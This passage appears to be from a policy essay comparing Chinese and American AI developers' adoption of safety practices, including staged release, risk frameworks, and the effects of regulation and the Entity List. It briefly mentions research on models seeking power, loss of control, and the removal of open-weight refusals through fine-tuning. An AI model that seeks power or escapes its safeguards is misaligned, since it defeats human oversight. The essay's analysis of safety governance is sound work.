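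The index also partly measures contact with the institute. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company that did. A company with more foreign contacts may therefore score higher without testing its models any better.

American practice is also changing. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. None of the nine companies it assessed had run a trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people with dangerous tasks, or published an independent review of its safety evaluations. Developers in the two countries could therefore become more alike because American companies do less about safety, which is not what supporters of the convergence argument hope for.

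### Promises and frameworks

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was an early Chinese signatory of an international safety pledge made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Along with companies such as OpenAI and Google, it promised that before the Paris summit of February 2025 it would publish a framework for severe risks, including the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too. Z.ai had still not published its own framework in June 2026.

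Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed a set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek was missing from a second round, which AI Frontiers considers conspicuous. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, sees a "surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. A reply, China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), warns that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials also use it for political stability. An American and a Chinese company that both promise "safety testing" may therefore mean quite different tests.

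Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has gone further than the companies. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI and reported test results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The framework sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five areas of risk and adds 17 harder scenarios to the test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself. It also describes a system in which AI attackers and defenders compete so that the defenders learn to repair weaknesses.

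The July 2025 report cites Inspect, a free testing tool that the British government's AI Security Institute released in May 2024. Such an incidental detail makes independent discovery less likely and suggests a lag of at most 14 months. But anyone can download Inspect, so the citation does not show that British and Chinese testers had talked.

Other Chinese organisations also test models. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for frontier risks. Its head, Yi Zeng, sat on the panel that graded companies for the *AI Safety Index*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT also ranked loss of control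 over advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Companies could register for another round of its tests in 2026 (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

A lack of knowledge in China is therefore unlikely to explain why companies publish so little. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, including work on biological misuse and on whether models seek power. More than two years later, the leading companies had still not published comparable tests of their own flagship models. Practice seems to have stalled between the research and company policy steps of the four-step convergence argument.

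### A framework for open-weight models

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the Shanghai framework for open-weight models. Many of the Shanghai framework's measures assume that a developer can monitor how people use a model and cut off anyone who abuses it. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

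The framework considers four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do without its safeguards, and how well society can withstand the harm. A release becomes too risky when the first three together outweigh the fourth. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the full weights with documentation and basic safety measures |
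| Yellow | Release in stages, or limit access to approved users |
| Red | Suspend or postpone the release |

Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model are equally good at planning a cyberattack, and both normally refuse to do it. The closed model's developer can rely partly on filters and on blocking suspicious accounts, but the open-weight model's developer has to assume that someone will remove the refusals with a little extra training and share the result. The framework therefore recommends testing a version that the developer has deliberately trained to misbehave, and treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

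American and Chinese developers may not need identical practices. If a Chinese company doesn't monitor its users, that may be because it chose to publish its weights rather than because it neglected safety. But publishing them gives it more reason to test before release.

The Future of Life Institute had urged Z.ai in July to publish a full safety framework, and the November document only partly meets that request. It gives recommendations to developers in general but doesn't commit Z.ai to following them or name anyone at the company who could stop a release. It also contains no formula for combining the four factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

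### How long one practice took to reach China

Staged release is the easiest safety practice to put a date on. A developer first gives a model to a small group, looks for problems, and then lets everyone download it. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text.

Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed publishing the weights because of cybersecurity risks. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then other users got access, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, whose team included Z.ai staff, and the published description does not include the evaluation results.

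For staged release and similar options, the framework cites Irene Solaiman's paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* and a report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Solaiman had worked on the release of GPT-2. The length of the lag depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting point | Date | Months until GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins releasing GPT-2 in stages | February 2019 | 90 |
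| Solaiman's paper | February 2023 | 42 |
| Seger's report | September 2023 | 35 |
| Concordia AI's Chinese report on responsible open-sourcing | April 2024 | 28 |
| Anthropic restricts access to Mythos | First half of 2026 | 7 or less |

The best estimate of the lag between publication and use is about three to three and a half years, based on the two papers the framework cites. But the framework appeared three months after GLM-5.3, so the citations don't prove that Z.ai's managers had those papers in mind when they delayed the weights. The estimate would also be shorter if an earlier Chinese case were found.

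Concordia AI published its Chinese report only seven months after Seger's, and Z.ai's staged release followed 28 months later. Most of the delay therefore came after the subject had reached China, so better access to foreign papers would have shortened it by a few months at most.

Z.ai may not have needed to hold back its earlier models, since a company has little reason to withhold a model that can do no serious damage. GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at hacking as leading American models, and Axios mentions vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model for similar reasons earlier that year. The Chinese lag in adopting the practice was a few months, measured from when models became this capable.

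Written risk thresholds give another estimate of the delay in adoption. Anthropic published the first company framework with such thresholds in September 2023, and Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own 22 months later. The three Chinese companies in the index still had none 33 months after Anthropic's. This suggests that a research institute can adopt a practice much sooner than companies in the same country.

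If contact between the two countries halves every seven years, about three-quarters of it would remain after 35 months, the time staged release took to spread to a Chinese company. If it halves every four years, about 60 per cent would remain after 35 months, and only a little over a third by the time a Chinese company adopted a practice that took twice as long to spread.

### Z.ai and the Entity List

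The US Commerce Department added Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) to the Entity List in January 2025, eight months after the company signed the Seoul commitments and a month before they were due. If contact drives the adoption of safety practices and listing reduces contact, Z.ai should have fallen behind DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which seems to be on the Entity List. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its separate list of Chinese military companies, but only five days after the index stopped collecting evidence.

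Z.ai's grade in July 2026 was practically the same as Alibaba's and higher than DeepSeek's. It was the only one of the three to answer the institute's questionnaire, and it has since released a model in stages and co-written a framework.

But this is a poor test of the contact explanation, because Z.ai kept many of its foreign ties, as the Entity List allows. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher from MIT, commented on the framework. It also drew on a workshop in Paris and another in Shanghai, which Concordia AI ran with FAR.AI, a safety organisation in California. Being listed may even have given Z.ai more reason to show foreign customers that it was responsible.

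The missed deadline is equally hard to interpret. The listing may have distracted Z.ai or made it less willing to keep a promise made alongside American companies. But other Chinese signatories, some of which were not on the list, didn't publish frameworks either. Z.ai's decision to sign in 2024 also suggests that, before it was listed, it was more interested in safety than its competitors, and that difference could have outweighed any harm from losing contact.

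Comparing developers by their actual contact with foreign researchers would be more useful. DeepSeek has the lowest grade of the three, and about half of the DeepSeek authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace had worked only in China. This would fit the contact explanation if staff at Z.ai and Alibaba had more foreign experience, but nobody seems to have published comparable figures for those companies. Even a perfect match between contact and grades would be weak evidence, because three developers can be ranked in only six orders and the two rankings would match one time in six by chance.

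The Western companies at the bottom of the index show that contact isn't enough. xAI is based in California and can hire staff from any American laboratory, and Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Yet both companies received lower overall grades than Z.ai and Alibaba, and the institute found no published tests for dangerous capabilities at Mistral. Contact doesn't make a company want to run such tests, though it may help one that already wants to.

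The history of the Chinese frameworks provides better evidence of contact. Concordia AI helped write both the Shanghai framework and Z.ai's, and its founder, Brian Tse, had earlier belonged to the network around Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Granovetter considered this sort of link between two communities important for new ideas. But if contact depends so heavily on one organisation, a travel ban or a loss of funding there could do more damage than the loss of many joint papers.

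### Regulation, customers and independent discovery

Chinese regulation may explain the pattern of grades better than contact does. National rules require companies to assess the security of public AI services before launch, label AI-generated material, and train models to refuse certain requests. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule explicitly covers catastrophic risks from advanced AI or specifies how to test for them. Chinese companies do fairly well in the areas these rules cover and badly in others. The institute's reviewers likewise attributed the Chinese companies' ratings on safety frameworks largely to regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership.

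The government has begun to address these risks in voluntary guidance. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 15 September 2025, mentions the risk of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends regular testing. The third version came out in September 2026, a month after the staged release of GLM-5.3, so it can't have caused that staging, although the second version might have contributed. Officials do not seem to have insisted on restrictions for every advanced model. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that they accepted the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

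The effects of regulation and foreign contact are also hard to separate because foreign ideas can reach companies through regulators. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the government drafted its 2025 framework with research organisations and leading companies. If TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turned Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests into a national standard, companies would adopt them because of regulation, even though the tests drew partly on foreign research.

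Foreign customers could have a similar effect. American companies such as Airbnb already build products on Chinese models, and a published framework might reassure them. European law also requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents, and these rules can apply to Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. But customers do not seem to be the main cause, since Alibaba, which sells cloud services in many countries, is only level with its Chinese competitor Z.ai in the index.

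Independent discovery is plausible for cybersecurity in particular. A developer whose model finds serious flaws in widely used software doesn't need a foreign paper to see the danger. Moonshot AI limited cyber offence about two months after Z.ai delayed its weights, perhaps because both companies had reached the same level of capability. Moonshot AI could equally have copied Z.ai, or both could have followed Anthropic.

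All these influences grew stronger between September 2025 and November 2026, when most of the Chinese steps occurred. With three graded companies and at least four explanations, almost any combination of causes would fit the evidence.

Differences between Chinese regions might eventually provide a better test. A 2022 Shenzhen regulation requires developers to assess high-risk AI applications in advance, but it doesn't cover Z.ai in Beijing, or DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang. If Tencent and Huawei, both based in Shenzhen, had started testing for dangerous capabilities earlier than similar companies elsewhere, this would support the regulatory explanation. But the Shenzhen regulation doesn't specify which risks to assess, so its effect on such tests may be small. A more precise draft standard in Shanghai would require tests of whether a model helps with phishing, password cracking and malicious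 code. If it took effect only in Shanghai, researchers could compare developers there with those in other cities.
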